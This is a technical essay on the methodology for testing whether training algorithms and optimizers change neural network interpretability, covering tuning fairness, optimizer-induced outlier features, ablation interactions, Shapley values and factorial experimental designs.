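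To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could, by freezing each at its average activity, while keeping the loss on the task below a target. They then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. They compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary code. Across a range of target losses, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

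Some of these circuits are small enough to follow by hand. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. A circuit for closing nested lists averages over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that the model would make errors on very long lists. It did, and similar dense models made the same errors. A successful prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit is.

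The count needs some caution because a connection is any nonzero weight between two nodes. Ten neurons that each read ten channels have 100 connections in a dense model and far fewer in a sparse one, even if the neurons' meanings are just as clear in both. Part of the 16-fold difference may therefore come from how the researchers built the models. Fewer connections make a circuit easier to trace, but comparing the number of nodes as well would help separate the two effects. The sparse models also kept only one in four activations, which Gao and colleagues found helpful in addition to weight sparsity. Unless the dense model had the same limit, the difference can't be attributed to weight sparsity alone. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), offers some independent support, finding that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights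 could be explained one by one, far more than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues also plotted curves of circuit size against loss. At a fixed total model size, making the weights sparser shrank the circuits but raised the loss. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights shrank the circuits and lowered the loss, which agrees with Kong and colleagues' result that width and parameter count have separate effects. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so models trained on different amounts of text wouldn't have been comparable even with the same architecture.

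Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and many of their neurons die during training. A comparison at equal compute would therefore match the sparse model with a far more capable dense one. Comparisons at equal compute and at equal loss are both legitimate, but only the second shows whether the sparse model is easier to read because of its structure or because it has learned less.

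### How a poorly tuned baseline creates a gain

Every training method has settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. Researchers usually spend weeks tuning their own method but take the baseline's settings from an earlier paper. Studies of optimizers have found that this uneven tuning has large effects on training speed.

Many papers had reported that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW baseline made it up to twice as fast. They then tuned eleven optimizers, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the fastest was about 1.1 times as fast. Using identical settings for every optimizer would also have been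 unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

The AlgoPerf benchmark requires one group of settings to work on nine different tasks. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results, in which an entry named AdEMAMix came second out of 13. AdEMAMix adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW, but the entry was set to phase in that average over 500,000 steps, and no task lasted much more than 100,000. The average was barely used, so the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the slow average came twelfth. Better settings alone raised the score of another optimizer, Muon, from 0.314 to 0.423.

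Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 random settings for each of four algorithms. The score in the table is the time allowed divided by the time needed to reach a target, averaged over the nine tasks. Some of the times are extrapolated. A setting fails if it scores 0.2 or less. DiLoCo here means AdamW with an extra, slower round of momentum updates, and NAdamW is AdamW with a different form of momentum.

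| Algorithm | Settings to tune | Share that failed | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.786 | 1.279 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.989 | 1.509 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.927 | 1.973 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.583 | 1.403 |

Which training algorithm performs best depends on the tuning effort. DiLoCo is best with five or fewer tries, NAdamW has the best single setting across tasks, and Muon is well ahead when each task gets its own setting. With five random tries, all five fail about 16% of the time for NAdamW and 44% for AdEMAMix. A paper that gave a baseline five tries could therefore easily have compared its new method with a network that had failed to train properly.

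None of these studies measured interpretability, but bad tuning could affect it. Too high a learning rate can kill units, and too low a rate can leave a layer close to its random starting weights. Keeping only the best of many settings also biases the comparison. Suppose two methods have the same average selectivity, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between settings. If a researcher tries 20 settings of the new method and keeps the most selective network, its score will be about 0.037 above average by luck alone, which looks like a gain over a baseline tried with only one setting.

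*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a good example of an equal search. Every optimizer gets the same number of trials, 50 or 100 depending on the task, over a largely shared grid plus any settings specific to that optimizer. Each trial runs for 20% of the full training length and serves only to choose settings. The best settings are then used for three full runs with new random seeds, and the benchmark reports the final result rather than the best one reached during training. A study of interpretability could choose settings by validation loss in the same way and examine the units only in the final runs. If it tunes for interpretability instead, both methods need the same number of trials, and the final score should come from new seeds.

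Giving each method the same number of trials does not quite equalize tuning effort, because a method with seven settings is harder to search than one with three, and researchers have decades of experience with which values work for backpropagation. It is worth plotting the result against the number of trials to see whether the baseline was still improving when the search stopped. The range of values also matters. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov and colleagues, 2025) ranked AdEMAMix above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon among the fastest, though both groups tuned carefully. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the number of examples per update.

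The tools for measuring interpretability need tuning as well. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning attempts for every combination of model and task, because the early attempts usually found circuits that were much too large. If they had made that effort only for the sparse models, the dense circuits would have looked more complicated than they were. The same can happen when someone chooses a sparse autoencoder's settings on one network and reuses them on another.

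## Testing whether an optimizer changes interpretability

Comparing two well-tuned optimizers can be much cleaner than comparing backpropagation with a local rule, because everything except how the gradient is used can stay the same. If one network is still more interpretable, there are few likely explanations other than the optimizer. Comparing optimizers is therefore a good way to look for evidence that the training algorithm itself matters.

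### How an optimizer can change the solution

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of optimizer affects which solution a network reaches. When a loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, optimizers differ mainly in how fast they reach the minimum. A neural network's loss has many minima, and an optimizer uses only the slope near its current position, so the minimum it reaches depends on its path. Different optimizers take different paths, so they may produce networks that fit the training data equally well but have learned different things.

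Even in a model with two weights, two optimizers can reach zero training loss and still predict differently on new examples. Suppose the model's prediction for its only training example is 3a + b, the right answer is 10, and the loss is (3a + b − 10)². Every pair of weights on the line 3a + b = 10 has zero loss. Starting from a = b = 0, gradient descent changes the weights in the ratio 3:1, because their gradients are in that ratio, and stops at (3, 1). Adam divides each gradient by that gradient's recent size, so without momentum it changes both weights equally and stops at (2.5, 2.5). If the prediction for a new example is b alone, the model trained with gradient descent predicts 1 and the model trained with Adam predicts 2.5.

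Real networks can also diverge in this way. Muon, a recent optimizer, treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, so that strong and weak directions get steps of the same size. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), transformers trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) generalized to a case missing from the training data, but those trained with Muon did not.

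Pascanu and colleagues also describe an optimizer that favours sparse weights. An existing method, Power-propagation, replaces each weight θ with a power of another number, such as φ², and trains φ. A small gradient step on φ then changes θ by about −4ηθ · ∂L/∂θ, so a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times less than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights tend to stay small, and researchers can delete them afterwards. Pascanu and colleagues note that an optimizer could do the same by multiplying each gradient by a power of the weight's size. Weight-sparse transformers have smaller circuits, so such an optimizer could plausibly make a network more interpretable. But Pascanu and colleagues accept that changing the model may achieve whatever changing the optimizer does, so even a real optimizer effect might not require the new optimizer.

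### Shampoo, forgetting and effective rank

Pascanu and colleagues experiment mainly with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how the gradients of different weights are related. An ordinary gradient measures the effect of changing each weight while the others stay fixed. Several weights may therefore correct the same error at once, overshoot and have to move back. The researchers suspect that this wasted movement spreads a network's activity over more dimensions than it needs. Adam doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales each weight's update separately.

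Pascanu and colleagues used SGD, AdamW and Shampoo to train networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in succession, each with the pixels shuffled into a different fixed order. In each of ten trials, the three networks started from the same weights. The researchers used one batch size throughout, tuned the other settings separately for each optimizer, and used test error to decide when to stop training on each task. After the third task, the Shampoo networks had the highest average accuracy across all three. The researchers attribute this advantage to less forgetting, because early stopping had given every optimizer a good result on each task. In the version with 100 hidden units, the Shampoo networks' activity also had a lower effective rank, meaning it occupied fewer dimensions.

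In a second experiment, a network learned the digits one pair at a time, for one epoch each. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and its activity patterns for different digits overlapped less.

These controls are better than those in most comparisons of learning rules, and the results are good evidence that the optimizer changes what a network represents. However, stopping on test error lets the test data influence the result. The experiments also don't directly test the explanation about wasted movement.

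Neither result measures interpretability, however. A common definition of effective rank, which Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, is

eRank = exp(−Σ q log q),

where each q is the share of the activity's total squared size that lies along one principal direction. Two directions with equal shares give 2, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. Rotating the units changes neither these shares nor the angles between activity patterns. Both measures would therefore have missed the loss of concept detectors in the rotated AlexNet. A low rank can also mean that a network has lost distinctions that a reader would want to find.

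Researchers disagree about whether higher or lower rank is better. Ruan and colleagues found that Muon gave vision transformers an average effective rank of 6.88, compared with 3.39 for SGD and 1.86 for Adam. They treat the higher rank as a sign of richer features, and report that Muon's features were more robust to corrupted inputs and more useful for new tasks. Pascanu and colleagues, however, present lower rank as an advantage of Shampoo, an optimizer closely related to Muon. Both findings may be correct, since a small network learning shuffled digits has little in common with a transformer trained on ImageNet. But rank can't be a stand-in for interpretability if higher and lower rank both count as improvements.

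Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which many researchers treat as an optimizer, also lowers rank. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) counted the principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance in a layer. In a layer halfway through one vision transformer, SAM reduced the number from 412 to 346. In a simple two-layer network, part of the reduction in rank came from units that SAM had made completely inactive. SAM also changes the objective, because it minimizes the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights rather than the loss at the weights themselves.

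### Why Adam can favour individual units

An optimizer could affect single units more directly by depending on the axes, meaning the particular coordinates in which the software stores the weights. Take the two weights from before and describe them with axes turned by 45 degrees:

u = (a + b)/√2, v = (b − a)/√2.

In the rotated axes, the direction of steepest descent changes from (3, 1) to (2.83, −1.41). Gradient descent follows this direction, so in the original axes it still moves along (3, 1). Adam without momentum takes equal steps of opposite sign, (1, −1), which are (1.41, 0) in the original axes. It now changes only a, and stops at (3.33, 0) instead of (2.5, 2.5). Adam's solution therefore depends on the axes, even though the problem is the same.

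Muon doesn't have this dependence. If a rotation R turns the gradient matrix UΣVᵀ into RUΣVᵀ, Muon's step changes from UVᵀ to RUVᵀ, which is the same step rotated.

An activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the architecture already singles out the neuron axes. The optimizer's effect is easier to see in a transformer's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Rotating the stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the stream's individual dimensions should have no special meaning. In practice, some of them carry far larger values than the rest.

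Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of these outlier dimensions in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them out of 1,280 dimensions. The researchers measured the outliers with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated its activations.

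Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. The outliers remained when they replaced layer normalization with a version that treats all directions alike. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, which made rounding errors an unlikely explanation. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but the outliers appeared in the coordinates where the layers did their calculations instead of in the residual stream. Adam was the most likely remaining cause, though they drew this conclusion only tentatively.

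In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter language model with Adam and with SGD plus momentum until both had the same loss, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. Matching the loss rules out the explanation that the SGD model had learned less. This is the clearest evidence here that changing only the optimizer can change how a network uses its individual dimensions.

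### Outliers also depend on the rest of the recipe

In larger models, the optimizer only partly explains outlier features. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci et al., 2024) used SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated axes taken from Shampoo. SOAP is a useful control because it keeps Adam's separate scaling of each axis but changes the axes. The table gives the paper's version of kurtosis, which is 1 when all units are equally active. The last two columns differ only in the optimizer.

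| Transformer block | AdamW, original settings | AdamW, no dropout and a higher learning rate | SOAP, no dropout and a higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.6 | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| With gated attention | 4.5 | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| Without the usual normalization layers | 3.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |

SOAP reduced the outliers in all three architectures, so the axes along which an optimizer scales its updates clearly matter. But changing the dropout and learning rate more than doubled the standard block's kurtosis under AdamW, and removing the normalization layers lowered it from 25.6 to 3.6 with the same optimizer. In the gated architecture, a researcher who compared SOAP with AdamW at its original settings would have concluded that SOAP makes outliers worse.

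*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an excess kurtosis of 1,819 with Adam and 0.04 with a Muon-based method. The method aims to prevent outliers because they make it difficult to store models at lower numerical precision. It also makes two changes to the architecture, using a single scale for all dimensions in each normalization layer and adding learned matrices next to the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and back. Muon without these changes gave 1,575, only 13% less than Adam. Muon with just one of the changes gave 67 in one case and 703 in the other.

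The Muon models normally used Adam for their embeddings, which can bring outliers back, but training the embeddings with Muon too still left an excess kurtosis of 361. It is unclear why changing the optimizer was enough for Caples and Neuhaus but not for Park and colleagues, because the latter's model was more than a hundred times larger.

The missing control is Adam with both architectural changes. Elhage and colleagues had already tried Adam with a very similar single-scale normalization and still found outliers, so the optimizer probably contributes to the 0.04. A single percentage for its contribution would be misleading because the amount depends on the architecture.

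### What one outlier does to other scores

Outliers can look like a change in features when they are mostly a change in scale. Suppose a layer has 100 independent units, each randomly +1 or −1 on every input. If one unit were made 20 times larger, it would be about the size of the most extreme outliers that Elhage and colleagues set out to explain.

| Score | All units the same size | One unit 20 times larger |
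|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis, as He and colleagues define it | 1 | 64 |
| Effective rank | 100 | 4.1 |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0 | 0.52 |

The larger unit carries the same information as before, and a linear layer above it could cancel the change by dividing one set of weights by 20, but all three scores change greatly. The layer also looks fairly sparse, although every unit is active on every input. Such outliers could account for part of the low effective rank that Ruan and colleagues found under Adam. Measuring the rank again after scaling every unit to the same variance would show how much of it they explain.

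The same doubt applies to *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), the study that comes closest to measuring individual neurons. It found that a GPT-2 model trained with AdamW had much sparser activity than one trained with Muon, especially in the layer inputs. The paper measures sparsity as L1/(√n·L2), which contains the same information as Hoyer's score but falls as activity becomes sparser.

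Liu and colleagues propose a theory to explain the difference. It builds on Bernstein and Newhouse's *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, which shows that Adam and Shampoo, without their running averages, are both forms of steepest descent that measure distance differently. According to Liu and colleagues, Adam's distance measure acts like an L1 penalty on a layer's inputs, which favours sparse activity, while Muon's acts like an L2 penalty. They tested this with two further optimizers built on the same principle, and the inputs were sparser whenever the theory implied an L1 penalty. This supports the theory more strongly than a comparison of two optimizers could. Counting near-zero activations would still be needed to show whether more units were inactive or a few just had very large activations.

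It is also unclear whether activations with or without outliers would be easier to interpret. He et al. derive an identity that shows part of the trade-off. When the similarities between inputs are fixed, lower kurtosis means stronger correlations between units. For example, a layer that outputs (1.41, 0) on every input keeps all its activity in one unit. Rotating that output by 45 degrees gives (1, 1), which has no outlier but makes the two units duplicates of each other. An axis-dependent optimizer could therefore hurt numerical precision but make individual dimensions easier to interpret, if the favoured dimensions correspond to recognizable features. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence from sparse autoencoders that learned features align with the outlier dimensions, but leave a proper test to future work.

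### A much lower loss with similar features

*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) reports a case in which the optimizer made little difference to feature quality. Oursland trained a single-layer model with 64 units on MNIST without labels, using SGD and Adam at four learning rates, three times each. The paper measures feature quality by linear-probe accuracy, which is how well a simple classifier can identify the digit from the units' activity.

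| Learning rate | SGD: loss | SGD: probe accuracy | Adam: loss | Adam: probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −520 | 92.2% | −745 | 92.9% |
| 0.001 | −676 | 92.6% | −999 | 93.5% |
| 0.01 | −795 | 93.6% | −1,215 | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | −967 | 93.5% | −1,420 | 93.1% |

At a learning rate of 0.1, Adam's loss was nearly 50% lower but its features were no better. The percentage means little because this loss has no natural zero. Oursland leaves open what Adam was improving, but Adam could have gained its whole advantage by making activity larger without changing what any unit responds to. The loss subtracts the logarithm of each unit's variance, so multiplying all the weights and biases by c raises each of the 64 logarithms by 2 ln c and lowers the loss by 128 ln c. The correlation penalty doesn't change, and the remaining term hardly changes as long as some units are at zero on every image.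 With c = 34, the loss falls by 451, which is almost the whole gap of 453 between the two optimizers. Comparing the size of the weights in the two networks would test this explanation.

A better comparison is between SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 and Adam at 0.001, because their losses are similar (−967 and −999). Both reach 93.5% probe accuracy. Changing SGD's learning rate moved probe accuracy by up to 1.4 points, more than changing the optimizer did at any single learning rate.

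This is evidence against assuming that a lower loss produces better features, but only weak evidence about interpretability. A linear probe can succeed even when the information about each digit is spread over many unreadable units. The same kind of classifier reaches about 92% on raw pixels, so there was little room for the optimizers to differ.

### Controls for an optimizer comparison

Very few studies, if any, seem to have directly tested how Muon, Shampoo or SAM affects neuron-level or sparse-autoencoder scores. Most of the evidence concerns rank, outliers, sparsity, forgetting or accuracy. It makes an effect on interpretability plausible but doesn't show the effect's size or even its direction.

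A direct test would need a separate sweep of learning rates for each optimizer, because the same learning rate can produce steps of very different sizes. Before scaling by the learning rate, the entries in Muon's update to a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix are typically about 0.03 in size, while Adam's can be close to 1. Reporting results only at each method's best learning rate can also mislead. Liu and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, forgets less than retraining all of a model's weights, but only when they chose the single best learning rate for each method. Over the full range of learning rates, full retraining with the original optimizer could learn as much as LoRA and forget less. Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026) similarly found in *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* that several of Muon's reported advantages depended on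 the settings.

A learning-rate sweep with AdamW also changes the effective weight decay if the decay coefficient λ stays fixed. At every step, the decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, so its effective strength is ηλ. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, decay alone would leave 37% of a weight after 10,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.02, it would leave almost nothing. Part of the sweep is therefore worth repeating with ηλ held constant.

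The two networks should also have the same loss. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), every network trains until its loss falls to 10⁻⁸. If networks are matched on data or training time instead, which optimizer does better can depend on which of the two is matched. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), AdamW and Muon started from matched weights, and Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs given the same data. With equal training time, AdamW did better on language and Muon did better on vision.

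An optimizer may only align existing features with units, so the measures should again include some that don't depend on that alignment, such as the readability of sparse-autoencoder features. The autoencoders for both networks also need the same optimizer. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that Muon sometimes trained its autoencoders up to five times faster than Adam, so an autoencoder trained with Adam for the same number of steps might look worse only because it was undertrained.

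The most informative control may be to run Adam in rotated axes, as SOAP does, but with a fixed random rotation. This changes the axes along which Adam scales its updates but keeps the architecture, objective and per-coordinate scaling the same. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models reached essentially the same loss as the original, so matching the loss may take no extra work. If the units became harder to read after the rotation, the likely cause would be Adam's dependence on the choice of axes. If they stayed just as readable, the activation function or the data would more likely explain why features line up with units.

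## Designing and analysing the ablation

Running Adam in rotated axes isolates one property of one optimizer. No single control can do the same for a learning rule that comes with its own encoding, normalization and width. The ablation, which removes or replaces parts of a method to find out which of them matter, has to cover all these changes in one experiment.

### The procedure in order

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, sets out an order of work for computing experiments, from the claim to the final report. Adapted to learning rules, it comes to seven steps:

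1. Write down a claim that a result could contradict. "Local learning is more interpretable" is too vague to fail. "With everything else fixed, this local rule raises the average class selectivity of hidden units" can fail.
2. List every difference between the two recipes, using the code as well as the paper. Include defaults that papers rarely mention, such as the starting weights, the batch size and the rule for stopping.
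3. Choose which differences to vary as factors, and make the rest the same in every network.
4. Before the main runs, fix the measure, the layers it covers, the treatment of dead units, the smallest effect of interest, the number of runs and the reasons for excluding a run.
5. Tune every arm with the same effort, then train it with new random seeds, running the arms in random order.
6. Reduce each network to one score, and report each effect with its interval.
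7. Compare the interval with outcomes written down in advance.

Suppose the smallest effect of interest is 0.03. If the 95% interval for the rule's effect lies entirely below 0.03, it counts against the claim, even if it is entirely above zero, because it rules out a gain large enough to matter. An interval entirely above zero that reaches 0.03 or more supports the claim. An interval that contains both zero and 0.03 leaves the question open.

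If two training runs differ in more than the training rule, the comparison tests those other differences too. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model, including a switch to the Muon optimizer. That switch also changed the learning rate, so Sengupta describes the result as a comparison of whole optimizer recipes. Bugs can also introduce hidden differences. During development, a faulty normalization routine leaked the next token to the model, but only at a particular width. Tests on smaller models had not caught the bug, and the resulting very low loss could have been mistaken for a real improvement.

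The smallest effect of interest should be based on what matters to someone using the network. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where 9 mm on a 100 mm scale of back pain is the difference at which patients say they feel "slightly better". A similar study in interpretability could find how much selectivity has to rise before people describe units more accurately. Until then, a figure such as 0.03 is a judgement, and researchers should explain why they chose it.

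### Why removing one component at a time can mislead

Researchers usually test a method with several parts by removing one part at a time. *NanoResearch* (2026) describes an automated research system that stores this as a rule, on the grounds that changing several things at once makes it impossible to tell which one mattered. Even when each of these comparisons is sound, together they can give a badly wrong account of the method.

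This invented case has two changes and uses average selectivity as the score.

| | Old encoding | New encoding | Effect of the encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| New rule | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Effect of the rule | 0.02 | 0.15 | |

Adding the rule to the baseline raises the score by 0.02, while removing it from the full method lowers the score by 0.15. The rule's measured effect depends on the order of the changes, as with rules and objectives.

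The whole gain is 0.30. Removing each change separately gives losses of 0.15 and 0.28, which add up to 0.43. Adding each change separately gives gains of 0.02 and 0.15, which add up to only 0.17. The discrepancy comes from the interaction, the amount by which the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains:

0.30 − 0.02 − 0.15 = 0.13.

Removal counts this 0.13 twice, once for each change, and adding changes to the baseline leaves it out.

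Removal can also make important changes look useless. Suppose either change alone raised selectivity from 0.40 to 0.68, and both together raised it to 0.70. Removing either one from the full method would lower selectivity by only 0.02, and researchers might conclude that neither matters. This could easily happen if a new rule and a sparsity penalty both made activity sparse.

Sengupta found a case in which testing a change alone would have been misleading. One of the five changes was a gate that scales the output of each attention layer, with the layers after it narrowed to keep the number of active parameters about the same. Added alone to the baseline, the gate lowered the loss by 0.019, several times the usual variation between runs. Averaged over combinations with the other changes, it raised the loss by 0.0018, which is within the noise.

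### Dividing a joint gain

A researcher can get one number for each change by averaging the gain it adds over all the orders in which the changes could be made. In the invented case, the rule adds 0.02 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, an average of 0.085. The encoding adds 0.15 if first and 0.28 if second, an average of 0.215. These averages are Shapley values, which come from the economic theory of how to divide a team's winnings. They always add up to the whole gain, here 0.30. *Concorde* (2025), which uses them to explain differences in processor speed, notes that no other division satisfies a certain set of fairness conditions.

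With two changes, the Shapley value assigns each change its effect alone plus half of the interaction, so the rule gets 0.02 + 0.13/2 = 0.085. The equal split is a convention. The four scores don't show that half of the interaction belongs to the rule, because the 0.13 appears only when both changes are present.

Such an average is useful when there are many changes and the goal is to find roughly which ones account for most of a gap. In one example in *Concorde*, small caches and a small queue for memory reads together slowed a processor, and slightly more of the slowdown was attributed to the caches. An engineer can use that to decide where to look first. The average is also a fair summary when the changes interact little, because every order then gives nearly the same answer.

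The Shapley value is a poor summary when a reader could adopt one change without the other. In the invented case, someone who adopts the rule will gain 0.02 with the old encoding or 0.15 with the new one, not the average of 0.085. A paper with these results should report the interaction itself and say that the rule does little without the new encoding. An average can even hide an effect completely. If a rule lowered selectivity by 0.10 with one encoding and raised it by 0.10 with another, its Shapley value would be zero.

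Shapley values also can't show whether two changes strengthen each other. *SaSi* (2025), which detects particles in electron-microscope images, reports positive values for two components of its method and calls their contributions complementary, but positive values alone would not show this. In the case where either change alone reached 0.68, each has a Shapley value of 0.15, although the two mostly duplicate each other.

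Whether a training rule and an encoding interact can depend on the scale used to measure the gain. If a rule raises selectivity from 0.20 to 0.30 with one encoding and from 0.40 to 0.60 with another, the gains are 0.10 and 0.20, but both are increases of 50%. There is therefore an interaction on the absolute scale but not on the relative one. The safest approach is to report the score for every combination of rule and encoding, so that readers can check both scales.

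### A factorial design for four changes

Exact Shapley values need a score for every combination of changes, so *HyperSHAP* (2025), which applies them to training settings, uses all possible subsets. A full factorial design supplies these scores. If the factors are the rule, encoding, normalization and width, each in the baseline's or the new recipe's version, there are 2⁴ = 16 cells, and five seeds per cell make 80 runs. Every cell uses the new method's objective, so that changing the rule doesn't also change the objective.

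Each run contributes to several comparisons at once. The rule's average effect compares the 40 networks trained with the new rule to the 40 trained by backpropagation, and the same 80 networks also show the effects of encoding, normalization and width. Reynolds (2026), in *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, recommends factorial designs to neuroscientists partly because of this efficiency. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error of the rule's average effect is

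0.02 × √(1/40 + 1/40) = 0.0045.

Comparing only two cells of five runs each would give 0.0126.

With more than two factors, this average effect no longer equals the Shapley value. With four, the average effect weights all eight settings of the other three factors equally, while the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/4 to the setting where those three are all old, 1/4 to the setting where they are all new, and 1/12 to each of the remaining six.

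A half-fraction trains eight of the 16 cells, so it needs 40 runs. One good choice is the baseline, the six cells with exactly two changes, and the full new recipe. Each factor is new in four of these eight cells, and every other factor is new in two of those four. This balance keeps the other factors' separate effects and pairwise interactions out of the rule's average effect.

However, this design can't separate some interactions. In these eight cells, the rule and encoding match (both old or both new) exactly when normalization and width match. The results would therefore look the same whether the new rule worked better with the new encoding or the new normalization worked better with the new width. The rule's interaction with normalization is likewise mixed with the interaction of encoding and width, and its interaction with width is mixed with that of encoding and normalization. Each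 factor's average effect is also mixed with the three-way interaction of the other factors.

Statisticians call this aliasing, and *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) classifies designs by how much aliasing they have. This half-fraction has resolution IV, so it separates average effects from pairwise interactions but mixes some pairwise interactions with each other. More seeds would not help, because they would only repeat the same eight combinations. Halving a three-factor design, the simplest example in *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024), is even riskier because it mixes each average effect with the interaction of the other two factors. A useless rule could then seem to work because the encoding and normalization interacted.

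The half-fraction also lacks the most important control, which is backpropagation with the new encoding, normalization and width. It is missing because it has three changes, and the half-fraction includes only networks with zero, two or four. Five extra runs would add it, bringing the total to 45.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of half-fraction to test four add-ons for a coding agent, and it too trained a combination that the fraction lacked. Adding up the average effects from its eight cells predicts a score of 0.923 for that combination on the easier set of tasks. The measured score was 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.018 over three runs, so the check showed no sign of a large missing interaction.

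If the objective also differs, it can be a fifth factor. A full design then has 32 cells, but a half-fraction has 16 and needs the same 80 runs as the full four-factor design. Sengupta's experiment had this layout, with two seeds per cell. The half-fraction confounds each pairwise interaction only with a three-factor interaction. When both rules can train on both objectives, it is probably a better use of 80 runs than the four-factor design.

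A 16-cell design estimates 15 effects. Even if none were real, 15 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive. Researchers should therefore choose one effect in advance as the primary test and correct the others for multiple testing. For a claim about the full new recipe, the primary test should compare that recipe with the cell that differs from it only in the rule. These two cells should get more than five runs each.

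### When a cell cannot be trained

Some training rules don't work in every cell. Forward-Forward, for example, needs normalization between layers. Researchers should tune a cell as thoroughly as the others before declaring it impossible, and report how many attempts failed. Krishnamachari recommends deciding in advance what counts as a failed run and never excluding a run because of its score.

Ho and colleagues gave failed runs a score of zero. That suits their agent, since an unreadable simulation file is useless. A zero would be misleading for interpretability, because a network that failed to train may have dead units with no defined selectivity, or a few units that fire so rarely that they score close to 1. Estimating the missing score from the other cells is no better, because it assumes that the factors don't interact, and the failure itself is evidence of a strong interaction.

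The better solution is to narrow the claim. If the new rule fails in all four cells without normalization, 12 cells and 60 runs remain. The eight cells with normalization form a complete factorial design for rule, encoding and width, so they give an unconfounded estimate of the rule's effect in normalized networks. The other four show the effect of normalization under backpropagation. The experiment can't show whether the rule would make unnormalized networks more interpretable, because the rule can't train them.

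Averaging all the remaining networks for each rule would give the wrong answer, because all the networks trained with the new rule have normalization but only half of the backpropagation networks do. If normalization raises selectivity by 0.10 and the choice of rule has no effect, the new rule would still seem to add 0.05.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) shows how an unequal mix of this kind can reverse a result. It measured how often a claim about a network's circuit changed between two reasonable analyses. With all circuit sizes pooled, claims changed in 73% of pairs for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones, so the discovered circuits seemed less stable. At a fixed size, the figures were 27% and 42%. Large random circuits touched every component and could support only one claim, which made them look stable.

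If the rule fails without normalization, a half-fraction loses two of its eight cells and is no longer balanced. A rule known to have this kind of dependence needs the larger design.

### One network is one data point

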